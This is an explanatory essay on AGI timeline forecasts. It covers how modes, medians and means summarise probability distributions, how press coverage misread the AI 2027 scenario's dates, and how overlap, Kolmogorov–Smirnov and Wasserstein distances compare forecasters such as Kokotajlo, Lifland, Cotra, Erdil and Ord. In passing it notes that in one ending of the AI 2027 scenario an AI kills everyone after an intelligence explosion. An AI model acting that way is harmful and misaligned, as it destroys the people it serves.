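# How large the disagreement over AGI timelines is when whole probability distributions are compared

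## What does a single AGI date leave out?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters make these forecasts. Governments, funders and people choosing careers use them to plan, because a project that would take ten years to produce results looks like a poor choice if AGI is three years away.

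Forecasters disagree a great deal about when AGI will arrive, and the disagreement is usually shown by comparing single dates. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, uses Amodei and Erdil as his examples of short and long timelines, and their dates are almost two decades apart.

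But the two dates summarize the forecasters' probability distributions in different ways. Amodei named the years he thought most likely, while Erdil's 2045 is a median, the year by which he thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The difference between them in years is therefore hard to interpret. The forecasts also concern different events, which is a separate problem.

### One forecast in full

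A single AGI date is, or should be, a summary of a timeline distribution, the forecaster's probabilities for every possible arrival date, including "never". There are two common ways to draw this distribution. The density is a curve, and the area under it between any two dates is the probability that AGI arrives between them. The cumulative curve shows the probability that AGI has arrived by each date, which is the total area under the density up to that date. It never falls, and it rises fastest where the density is highest.

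Daniel Kokotajlo is a good example because he publishes his whole probability distribution. He is a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and he is one of the most prominent people who expect AGI soon. He forecasts a demanding version of AGI, which he defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's probability density peaked in 2028, making that the mode, or single most likely year. But he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by that point. His median, the date by which he gave a 50% chance, was in 2030. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which he gave a 10% and a 90% chance. The range between them is the 80% interval, and his ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

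Ord also divides this curve by US presidential term. The term ending in January 2029 gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and everything later 24%. The cumulative probability is therefore 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. It rises by roughly nine percentage points a year until 2033, but by less than one a year after January 2037, since it doesn't reach 90% until after 2050.

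Most published timelines rise steeply, peak early and have a long tail to the right, because AGI cannot arrive before today but has no latest possible arrival date. In such a right-skewed curve, the mode comes before the median.

The mean comes later still, if it exists at all. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short online note from April 2026, began with its author's puzzlement over casual remarks like "I have a two-year timeline". The natural reading is the mean date, but that is infinite or undefined for a forecaster who puts any probability on AGI never arriving, say because a catastrophe or a permanent ban might come first. A conditional mean avoids this problem by counting only the futures where AGI arrives. The author guessed that most people are referring to the median. A reader replied that they preferred the mode, and pointed out that modes make timelines look shorter.

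Giving some probability to "never" affects the median less, but still makes it later. The median is still a date as long as "never" gets less than half of the probability. If a forecaster gives "never" 10%, the cumulative curve levels off at 90%, so no date marks the 95th percentile.

### Equal medians, unequal forecasts

How much can two people disagree while quoting the same median? Quite a lot, and a made-up pair of forecasters is enough to show it. Suppose both say "ten years", and suppose both curves are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Two numbers then fix the whole distribution: the median *m*, and the log-spread σ, which sets how wide the curve is. The probability of arrival within *t* years is

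P(T ≤ t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve. Give the narrow forecaster σ = 0.5 and the wide one σ = 1.5. For arrival within three years, ln(3/10) is about −1.20. Dividing by 0.5 gives −2.41, and Φ(−2.41) is about 0.8%. Dividing by 1.5 gives −0.80, and Φ(−0.80) is about 21%. The two forecasters share a headline and differ about 26-fold on whether AGI comes in the next three years.

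| | Narrow (σ = 0.5) | Wide (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 7.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Median | 10 years | 10 years |
| Mean | 11 years | 31 years |
| 80% interval | 5.3 to 19 years | 1.5 to 68 years |
| Arrival within 3 years | 0.8% | 21% |
| Arrival within 5 years | 8% | 32% |
| No arrival within 30 years | 1.4% | 23% |

The wide forecaster is hard to classify as having a short or long timeline, because the same distribution has a mode of one year, a median of ten years and a mean of thirty-one years. Compared with the narrow forecaster, the wide one assigns a higher probability to AGI arriving within the next three years and also a much higher probability to it not arriving by the middle of the century.

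Comparing single dates can also overstate disagreement. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 10 years and a log-spread of 1, and another has a median of 20 years and a log-spread of 2. Their medians are a decade apart, but both give a 24% probability of arrival within five years, because doubling the spread exactly offsets the later median at that date. Within three years, the forecaster with the later median gives the higher probability, 17% against 11%. The decade between their medians is almost irrelevant to anyone whose plans depend on the next few years.

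Something like this happens with real forecasts, since a small change of opinion can move the median by many years where the cumulative curve is flat. In 2018 Kokotajlo put 30% on human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he put 40% on it. His colleague Eli Lifland later reconstructed these views and translated them very roughly into medians of 2070 and 2050, so a rise of ten percentage points in the probability by 2040 moved the median twenty years earlier. The translation needs an assumption about the rest of the curve, and Lifland hedged it with a "maybe", but the direction of the effect is right.

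### How 2027 became 2034

The best-documented case of a date misleading people involves Kokotajlo's own work on AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, coding agents become good enough during 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. This leads to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives by early 2028. In one ending, AI kills everyone. The scenario drew a very large audience, and many readers took the year in its title for the authors' prediction.

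The date in *AI 2027* began as Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which had been 2027 since late 2022 and was still 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By February 2025 his median had slipped to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post by one of the scenario's co-writers, acknowledges this and says the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that roughly four in five futures would go more slowly. Lifland gave much the same account in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the date began as the lead author's median, and by publication everyone on the team saw it as one of the most likely years, or close to the most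 likely.

The year in the title was a mode, the single most likely year, and an early one. At the end of December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and newspapers noted that its dates were later.

The Guardian's story of 6 January 2026, which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". It reported that the date for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* drew the same contrast, but also mentioned a delay of "about" three years, which doesn't match a move from 2027 to 2034. Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went furthest, presenting the scenario as a firm prediction that the world would end in April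 2027 and then saying the authors had gone back on it.

AI Futures Project responded on 27 January with a post by Lifland, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which described three kinds of error in the articles. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident in the 2027 date. This criticism seems slightly unfair to the Guardian, which did say that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. Several articles compared the old mode with an output of the new model or with Kokotajlo's new median. Several also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the default display used inputs from Lifland, who expects AGI years later than Kokotajlo does.

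The 2034 figure on the website was the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value, so it was not strictly anyone's median forecast. Finding the median forecast requires running the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and taking the middle result, and the post warns that the two dates can differ significantly. The papers therefore compared Kokotajlo's most likely year for one event with a model run on Lifland's inputs for a later and more extreme event.

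The authors' own figures for the median arrival of AGI, in the sense of an AI at least matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, look like this:

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

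Measured from median to median, Kokotajlo's forecast moved by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026, and Lifland's moved by three and a half. These figures follow the post in reading a bare "2028" as the middle of that year. The newspapers' contrast suggests a change of seven years. Kokotajlo's most likely year moved even less than his median, from 2027 at publication to 2028 in the curve that Forethought reproduced the following spring.

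The group did lengthen its timelines. Readers were always likely to notice a year in the title more than a footnote, and the group accepted part of the blame for the confusion because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

The table also shows that the two forecasters' medians were eleven years apart when the draft began and still about three years apart at publication. The single date on the cover, 2027, hid this disagreement and made a change of mind look bigger than it was.

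The mistake was still being made in October, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median from 2027 to 2034. Neither year was his median at the time he was supposed to have held it. By October, his actual forecasts had also moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) had announced in April that the group's AGI medians had come forward again by about a year and a half.

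### Two points on the curve

The simplest improvement on a single date is to give two, as Adamczewski (2024) recommends in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of a large survey of AI researchers. The survey asked when machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. In Adamczewski's analysis, the combined answer has a median of 2073, but he advises against quoting it. He recommends saying that the experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. For a shorter summary, he suggests saying that it is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

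The version with percentages is much better. Without them, "between 2048 and 2103" looks like the full range of plausible dates, but it covers only 60% of the probability. It leaves out the 20% chance that AGI arrives before 2048, which is what a government planning for the 2030s would most want to know about.

Two points on a forecaster's probability curve show how wide it is, and they determine it completely if it belongs to a family with two parameters, such as the lognormal. Reporting two points would distinguish the made-up forecasters who both said "ten years". The narrow one would give a 20% chance of AGI within about seven years and 80% within about fifteen, while the wide one would give 20% within about three years and 80% within about thirty-five. Real beliefs need not follow any such family, and two points still leave out the far tail and the probability that AGI never arrives.

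Ord is less hopeful that any short summary can convey a distribution. He writes that academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people hear a deadline and may complain if it passes without the event. If Kokotajlo told a policymaker "four years", the policymaker would take that to mean three to five. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary, even though it understates how much information the distribution contains. He also suspects that a good part of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One side stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, the other that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both are true on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

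Headline dates can exaggerate the disagreement over AGI, since two people may name dates decades apart even though their probability curves largely overlap. They can also hide disagreement when two people name similar dates but one puts the chance of AGI by 2030 or 2035 many times higher than the other. Whether they do either depends on how wide the actual curves are and where they cross, so testing this requires a measure of distance that uses the whole curve.

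## How can the distance between two timeline distributions be measured?

Statisticians have many ways to measure the distance between two probability distributions, and the same pair can be close on one measure and far apart on another. Gibbs and Su (2002) reviewed ten of the most important measures in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* and concluded that a measure should be chosen carefully.

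A handful of distance measures is enough for comparing AGI timelines, and two made-up forecasters, A and B, show how the measures differ. At the end of 2026, A's median wait for AGI is five years and B's is twenty, so their median dates are the end of 2031 and the end of 2046. Both forecasts are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural log of the wait. Both forecasters are therefore quite uncertain, with 80% intervals of 1.4 to 18 years for A and 5.6 to 72 years for B.

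### The gap between medians

The simplest measure is the difference between the medians, which is 15 years for A and B. This measure ignores the width of the curves. It also treats every 15-year gap alike, even though A and B disagree about whether AGI is likely in the next decade, while forecasters with medians of 45 and 60 years would both think it unlikely.

Dividing one median wait by the other distinguishes gaps that subtraction treats as equal. If A's median is 5 years away and B's is 20, B's wait is four times as long as A's, whereas 60 years is only a third longer than 45. But the ratio depends on when the counting starts. If A and B keep the same median dates for two years, their waits shrink to 3 and 18 years, and the ratio rises from four to six. The ratio also ignores the width of the distributions.

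### Overlap

Draw both densities on the same axes and shade the area that lies under both curves. That area is the overlap. If f(t) is A's density and g(t) is B's, then

overlap = ∫ min( f(t), g(t) ) dt.

The overlap runs from 0, when the forecasters have no possible date in common, to 1, when their curves are identical. If both forecasters give some probability to "never", the smaller of those two probabilities also counts towards the overlap.

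One minus the overlap is the total variation distance, which is also half the total area between the two densities:

total variation = 1 − overlap = ½ ∫ | f(t) − g(t) | dt.

Gibbs and Su point out that the total variation distance can be interpreted as an upper bound on disagreement. Two forecasters' probabilities for any event that depends only on the arrival date, such as "AGI arrives in an even-numbered year", cannot differ by more than this distance.

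Computing the overlap usually takes numerical integration, but there is a shortcut for two normal curves of equal width. Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, give the formula, which needs only the distance between the centres and the standard deviation. For lognormal curves, which are normal in log time, it becomes

overlap = 2Φ( −ln(ratio of medians) / 2σ ),

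where σ is the shared log-spread. For A and B the ratio is 4, and ln 4 is 1.386. Half of that is 0.693, and Φ(−0.693) is 0.244, so the overlap is about 0.49. Two people whose medians are fifteen years apart share almost half of their probability.

The overlap depends heavily on the width of the distributions. With the same medians, it falls to 0.17 when the log-spread is 0.5 and rises to 0.73 when the log-spread is 2. Two forecasters with a log-spread of 2 would need medians of 5 and 80 years to overlap as little as A and B do.

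Pastore and Calcagnì also describe overlap as a measure of how easily someone could mistake one distribution for the other. Suppose somebody draws an arrival date from either A's curve or B's, and an observer has to guess which. The best rule is to guess A if the date is less than ten years away and B otherwise. This rule is wrong for 24% of A's dates and 24% of B's, and these two error rates add up to the overlap. AGI will arrive at most once, so there will be at most one real date to compare with the forecasts, and it may be weak evidence of which forecaster had the better curve.

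The overlap depends on the whole shape of both curves, but most forecasters publish only two or three points, so an analyst has to fill in the rest. In Pastore and Calcagnì's example of exam scores for 22 men and 59 women, the overlap was 0.91 when both groups' scores were assumed to follow normal curves, but 0.66 when the curves were estimated from the data. Some of the difference is probably due to the bumps one expects in a small sample, but an analyst should not quote an overlap computed from a fitted curve to two decimal places as if the forecaster had supplied it.

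### Probabilities by a fixed date

A government deciding what to do before 2035 may only need to compare the two forecasters' probabilities that AGI will have arrived by then, rather than their whole distributions. It can subtract one probability from the other or take an odds ratio.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p). A gives a 72% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, or odds of about 2.6, and B gives 21%, or odds of about 0.27. The gap is 51 percentage points and the odds ratio is 9.6.

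| By the end of | A | B | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5.4% | 0.14% | 5 | 41 |
| 2028 | 18% | 1.1% | 17 | 20 |
| 2030 | 41% | 5.4% | 36 | 12 |
| 2035 | 72% | 21% | 51 | 9.6 |
| 2036 | 76% | 24% | 51 | 9.6 |
| 2046 | 92% | 50% | 42 | 11 |
| 2076 | 99% | 82% | 17 | 20 |

The two columns on the right move in opposite directions. The gap in points is largest at ten years (2036), where the odds ratio is smallest, and the odds ratio is largest for next year. How far apart A and B look therefore depends on both the measure and the year chosen.

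Both measures are legitimate, but they have different uses. Percentage points are the natural unit for calculating expected value. If a project is worth a million dollars when AGI arrives by some date and nothing otherwise, each point of probability adds ten thousand dollars to its expected value. For weighing evidence, it is more natural to use odds. An observation that is twenty times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 as if it doesn't will multiply anyone's odds by twenty, which would take B from 1% to roughly A's 18%. Measured in odds, A and B are far apart on 2028, even though both think AGI will probably not have arrived by then.

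Unlike the ratio of probabilities, the odds ratio also shows the same size of disagreement whether one compares the chances that AGI has arrived or that it hasn't. By the end of 2076, A's probability of arrival is only 1.2 times B's, which looks like near-agreement, but B's probability that AGI has still not arrived is 17 times A's. Dividing A's odds by B's gives 20 for arrival and 1/20 for non-arrival, which is the same disagreement inverted.

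A fixed-date comparison says nothing about other dates, of course.

### How overlap limits the gap at every date

Overlap and fixed-date gaps look like unrelated measures, but the overlap sets a ceiling on the gap in points at every date.

Let F(t) and G(t) be the cumulative curves of A and B. The gap between them at date t is the area between the densities up to that date, with the stretches where B's density is higher counting as negative:

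F(t) − G(t) = ∫₀ᵗ ( f(s) − g(s) ) ds.

Leaving out the negative stretches can only make the result larger, and so can carrying on past t to include every later stretch where A's density is higher. The result is the whole area that lies under A's curve but above B's. Since the total area under A's curve is 1 and the part it shares with B is the overlap, this area is 1 − overlap. Swapping the two forecasters gives the same limit for gaps in the other direction. So, for every date t,

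| F(t) − G(t) | ≤ 1 − overlap.

The same limit holds when the forecasters give some probability to "never", provided that the overlap includes the part of it they share.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative curves at any date. By the argument above, it can never exceed the total variation distance. The two are equal if A's density is higher than B's at every date before some crossing point and lower at every date after it. The gap at the crossing point is then the sum of the density differences over all the dates where A's density is higher and none where it is lower, so it equals 1 − overlap.

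A and B are such a case. Their densities cross once, at ten years, which is the geometric mean of 5 and 20. The probability of AGI by then is 75.6% under A and 24.4% under B. The difference of 51 points equals one minus their overlap of 0.49. The gap at the end of 2035 is only a fraction of a point smaller, so it is almost the largest their overlap allows.

Medical statisticians use the same result to judge diagnostic tests. For a blood test with a given cut-off, the Youden index is the share of ill people above the cut-off minus the share of healthy people above it. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) equates the highest value of this index over all cut-offs with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient* (2026) cites an earlier proof that this maximum equals 1 − overlap when the two groups' densities cross once,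 but not otherwise.

The densities of two timelines sometimes cross more than once. The narrow and wide forecasters who both said "ten years" have log-spreads of 0.5 and 1.5, and their densities cross at 4.6 and 22 years. Their overlap is 0.52, nearly the same as that of A and B, which would allow their probabilities to differ by up to 48 points. Yet their cumulative curves are never more than 24 points apart, so they differ by at most 24 points on any deadline. The full 48-point gap appears only for the window between the two crossings. The narrow forecaster gives an 88% chance that AGI arrives between 4.6 and 22 years from now, and the wide one gives 40%. Two pairs of forecasters can therefore both have an overlap of about a half but disagree by very different amounts about deadlines.

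The limit is also useful in reverse because it needs no assumption about the shape of either curve. If one forecaster gives 72% by the end of 2035 and another gives 21%, their overlap is at most 0.49. A single pair of published percentages can therefore rule out a high overlap, but it can't establish one.

High overlap guarantees that two forecasters' probabilities are close in percentage points at every deadline, but it doesn't limit the ratio of their odds. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and another gives 0.01%. Their curves could be almost identical otherwise, with an overlap of 0.99, but their odds ratio for that date is about 100. Ratios this large can occur when both forecasters consider an event unlikely, as many people do AGI in the next two years.

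### Distance in years

Overlap is a pure number, and it is natural to want an answer in years that still uses the whole curve. The Wasserstein distance gives one. It is the area between the two cumulative curves:

W = ∫ | F(t) − G(t) | dt.

The height of this area is a probability and its width is in years, so the area is also in years. The width of each horizontal slice is the gap between A's and B's dates at one percentile. The gap is about 4 years at the 10th percentile, 15 years at the median, and 54 years at the 90th percentile. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap over all percentiles, about 25 years. Because B's date is later at every percentile, this is also the difference between B's mean wait of 33 years and A's of 8 years.

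The Wasserstein distance is also called the earth mover's distance, from the idea of turning one pile of earth into another with as little work as possible. Turning A's curve into B's requires moving 51% of the probability, which is the total variation distance. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far that probability moves. Here, the 51% that moves travels an average of 48 years.

Only about 3 of the 25 years in the Wasserstein distance come from differences between the cumulative curves before the end of 2035, while about 8 come from differences after 2076. The distance is therefore a poor guide to whether two forecasters would plan differently for the next decade.

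It can even rise when the overlap rises. In the following table, A's and B's medians stay at 5 and 20 years while the log-spread of both changes.

| | Log-spread 0.5 | Log-spread 1 | Log-spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap at any date | 83 points | 51 points | 27 points |
| Wasserstein distance | 17 years | 25 years | 111 years |
| A and B on arrival by the end of 2028 | 3.3% and 0.0002% | 18% and 1.1% | 32% and 12% |
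| Odds ratio for the end of 2028 | about 17,000 | 20 | 3.4 |

As the forecasters become less certain, their distributions move closer together when measured by overlap, the largest gap or the odds ratio for 2028, but much further apart when measured by Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance of 111 years comes from the far tails, since with a log-spread of 2, B assigns a one-in-ten chance to a wait of more than 250 years. Few forecasters have thought hard about whether their 90th percentile is 100 years away or 250, so I would guess such figures deserve little weight.

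An example from Gibbs and Su shows how sensitive the Wasserstein distance is to small amounts of probability placed far away. If a distribution has all its probability at zero and a fraction 1/n of it is moved to the point n, the distance between the original and new distributions is 1, however large n is and however small the fraction becomes. For timelines, moving 1% of a forecaster's probability a thousand years later adds ten years to the distance but reduces the overlap by at most 0.01. If two forecasters give different probabilities to "never", the distance is infinite unless the analyst cuts the curves off at some horizon.

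A single number of years also combines disagreement about when AGI will come with disagreement about how uncertain to be. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by comparing the forecasters' central intervals at every level, such as the middle 50% and the middle 80%. If one interval lies inside the other, the whole difference counts as dispersion. Otherwise, the distance one interval would have to move to fit inside the other counts as shift, and the difference in their lengths counts as dispersion. Averaging over all levels splits the Wasserstein distance exactly into a shift part and a dispersion part.

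The Wasserstein distance between the two forecasters who both said "ten years" is 22 years, and all of it is dispersion, because the narrow forecaster's intervals always lie inside the wide one's. For A and B, about 8 of the 25 years are shift and 17 are dispersion. Dispersion is the larger part even though A and B have the same log-spread, because the distance is measured in years. Each forecaster's 80% interval runs from about 0.28 to 3.6 times their median, but B's is four times as long as A's in years.

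### Calendar time or log time

Forecasters often plot timelines on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from one year to ten is the same as from ten to a hundred. On that axis, A's and B's curves have the same shape and B's is further to the right, so their whole disagreement is shift. The Wasserstein distance between them is ln 4, or a factor of four, whatever log-spread they share, so the 17, 25 and 111 years in the table all become ln 4.

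The overlap doesn't change at all. To see why, replace t with u = ln t. A short interval of time dt becomes an interval of width dt/t, so the density has to grow by a factor of t for the interval to hold the same probability. Both forecasters' densities grow by the same factor at the same date. The lower of the two curves therefore grows by that factor as well, and the narrower width cancels it:

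min( t·f(t), t·g(t) ) · dt/t = min( f(t), g(t) ) dt.

Adding up these slices gives the same shared area as before. Pastore and Calcagnì note that this holds for any smooth transformation that preserves the order of the dates, and Gibbs and Su note that the largest gap between cumulative curves also stays the same. Fixed-date probabilities don't change either, since "by the end of 2035" is the same event on any axis. This is an advantage for AGI, where people argue about whether to measure progress in years or in the growth of computing power. As long as both forecasters' dates convert in the same way, nobody has to settle that argument before computing an overlap.

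A drawback of overlap is that it ignores how far apart two dates are. If one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive during 2028, another is certain of 2031 and a third of 2091, every pair has an overlap of zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 3 years between the first two forecasts and 60 between the last two. Cumings-Menon, Shin and Sill (2021), in *Measuring Disagreement in Probabilistic and Density Forecasts*, prefer a Wasserstein measure for this reason. They admit that the choice is subjective, and they cite a dissertation that lists invariance to such transformations among the properties a good measure of disagreement should have.

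The objection matters less for most AGI timelines than in that example, because the distributions are so wide that they nearly always overlap somewhat. Overlap stops being a useful measure mainly when forecasters are very confident.

### How economists measure disagreement

Economists have used these measures because some central banks ask forecasters for whole distributions. The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999. They give a single best forecast for euro-area growth, inflation and unemployment, and divide their probability for each among a set of ranges.

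*A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2018) used the survey to compare disagreement between best forecasts with disagreement between distributions. It computed the Wasserstein distance between each pair of forecasters' distributions, then averaged each forecaster's distances from all the others. When two distributions differ only in location, this distance equals the gap between their medians, so any difference between the two measures must come from shape.

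Differences between best forecasts explained 63% to 76% of the variation in the Wasserstein measure, depending on the variable. They explained 62% to 80% when the best forecasts were far apart, but only 4% to 20% when they were close together. A large gap between best forecasts is therefore a fair guide to the distance between distributions, but a small gap is almost useless as one. If the same holds for AGI timelines, comparing whole distributions will add the most when people's dates are similar. The parallel is loose, since forecasts of next year's inflation are far narrower than AGI timelines.

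Cumings-Menon and colleagues applied a related measure to the growth and inflation forecasts in the same survey. Their version of the Wasserstein distance compares each forecaster's distribution with a central one and squares the gaps between percentiles. For normal distributions, this measure equals the variance of the forecasters' means plus the variance of their standard deviations. Those two parts accounted for nearly all of the disagreement in the survey, although the forecasters' distributions were not exactly normal.

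The two parts sometimes moved in opposite directions. Forecasters agreed more about average inflation several years ahead than about inflation five or six quarters ahead, probably because the central bank had a target close to 2%. But they disagreed more about how uncertain to be over the longer horizon. A survey that collected only best forecasts would have recorded only the greater agreement.

A more recent alternative puts less weight on the tails. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, measures a group's disagreement from the divergences between every pair of its members. For distributions over a single number, such as an arrival date, one suitable divergence is the Cramér distance,

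∫ ( F(t) − G(t) )² dt.

The Cramér distance squares the gaps, so small ones in the distant future count for very little, and the distance between A and B falls from 25 years to about 7. It is also the same in both directions, unlike the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on which forecast comes first. But "7 years" has no simple meaning here, because it isn't the average delay between any two dates.

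All the measures in years are hard to apply to open-ended ranges. In the first quarter of 2009, during the financial crisis, the lowest range for growth in the European survey was "−1% or less", and many forecasters put a large part of their probability there. Nobody could tell how deep a recession they expected, and Rich and Tracy left that quarter's growth forecasts out of their analysis. Cumings-Menon and colleagues gave the end ranges the same width as the others, which is convenient but arbitrary.

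AGI timeline forecasts nearly always end with an open range, "later than that, or never", which can hold a lot of probability, like the 24% that Kokotajlo put after January 2037. An analyst who closes that range at 2050 will get a very different Wasserstein distance from one who closes it at 2150. The overlap is much safer, because guessing how two forecasters would spread their probability within the open range can change it by at most the smaller of their two probabilities for that range.

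## How much do named forecasters' distributions overlap?

Real forecasters are harder to compare than A and B, because they rarely forecast the same event on the same day. The best exception is Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023 between Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of Epoch. All three forecast when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This milestone is about what AI can do, so it could be reached before any employer replaced anyone. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

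### Three curves from 2023

The forecasters also drew their probability curves. Habryka warned that the drawings were very rough and captured only the broad differences. They were least reliable in the right tail and the left tail, which holds the probability of AGI in the next few years.

The dialogue's summary gives no percentiles except the medians, so any overlap figure requires an assumption about how wide the distributions are. As an illustration, the table treats all three as lognormals with the same log-spread. The second row is the natural starting point because it uses the same spread as A and B.

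| Log-spread of all three curves | Kokotajlo and Cotra | Cotra and Erdil | Kokotajlo and Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

On the second row, Cotra's distribution shares more than half of its probability with Kokotajlo's and with Erdil's, although her median is nine years later than Kokotajlo's and twenty-seven years earlier than Erdil's. The two overlaps are nearly equal because her median wait for AGI was about three times Kokotajlo's, and Erdil's was about three times hers. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's distributions share a quarter of their probability.

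The overlap between Kokotajlo and Erdil ranges from almost nothing to more than half, depending on the spread assumed, which nobody stated. Later forecasts suggest which spreads are realistic. For a lognormal, the log-spread is the natural log of the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th, divided by 2.56. Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 had those percentiles at roughly 1 and 25 years, which gives 1.3. Toby Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years gives 1.4. If the three forecasters were about as uncertain in 2023, the third row is more realistic than the second.

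Erdil's remarks in the dialogue let us check the overlap without assuming lognormal distributions. He gave a 50% chance that he would eventually think a leading compute-based model, which forecasts AGI from growth in computing power, had captured most of what mattered. If such models were basically right, he expected to agree with Cotra. Taken literally, this means half the probability in his distribution was spread roughly as hers was, so the two overlapped by at least half, whatever the other half looked like.

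The same remark matters even more for the near term, because it implies that Erdil's probability for any date is at least half of Cotra's. With a log-spread of 1, the chances of arrival by the end of 2030 are 71% for Kokotajlo, 27% for Cotra and 4% for Erdil. Half of Cotra's figure would be 13% for Erdil, more than three times what the lognormal gives him. At 13%, the odds ratio between Kokotajlo and Erdil falls from about 58 to about 16. A log-spread of 1.5 would give Erdil 12%, so his curve was probably closer to that width. Using 1.5 for him alone raises his overlap with Kokotajlo from 0.25 to 0.35.

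Ord thought the drawings showed "a lot of overlap". That is fair for the neighbouring pairs, but less so for Kokotajlo and Erdil, whose distributions overlap by less than half unless both curves were very wide.

### The same people in early 2026

By early 2026, Kokotajlo was forecasting AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a more demanding milestone than the automation of remote jobs. His median was 2030. Ord's forecast in Forethought was for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, and he gave about a one in five chance of arrival within five years.

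Both men gave three percentiles, so estimating their overlap takes less guesswork. One way to complete each curve is to fit half of a lognormal below the median and half of another, usually wider, above it. For Kokotajlo, this method gives a 62% chance of AGI by January 2033 and 74% by January 2037, close to the 63% and 76% from Ord's division of the curve by presidential term. The match is worse for January 2029, where the method gives 34% and Ord's division gives 28%, so the results are accurate to perhaps five percentage points.

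When completed this way, the two distributions share about 68% of their probability, even though Kokotajlo is a prominent member of the short-timeline camp and Ord is a philosopher who argues against having short timelines. Their cumulative probabilities differ most at the start of 2032, when Kokotajlo's is 57% and Ord's is 25%.

Erdil's distribution is harder to compare because the only number available for him is a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. If his log-spread is between 1 and 1.5, his overlap with Kokotajlo's completed curve is between 0.53 and 0.61.

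Medians are much easier to find than whole distributions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how fifteen forecasts moved between 2023 and April 2026, including those of all three people in the dialogue. It adds approximate confidence intervals and treats every forecast as a date when most cognitive labor will be automated. These approximations are good enough to show who moved and in which direction, but too rough to measure how much the distributions overlap.

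### Disagreement among people with early dates

The best published percentiles come from Kokotajlo's team. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave three percentiles for the arrival date of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. This is a narrower and earlier milestone than AGI. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

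| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

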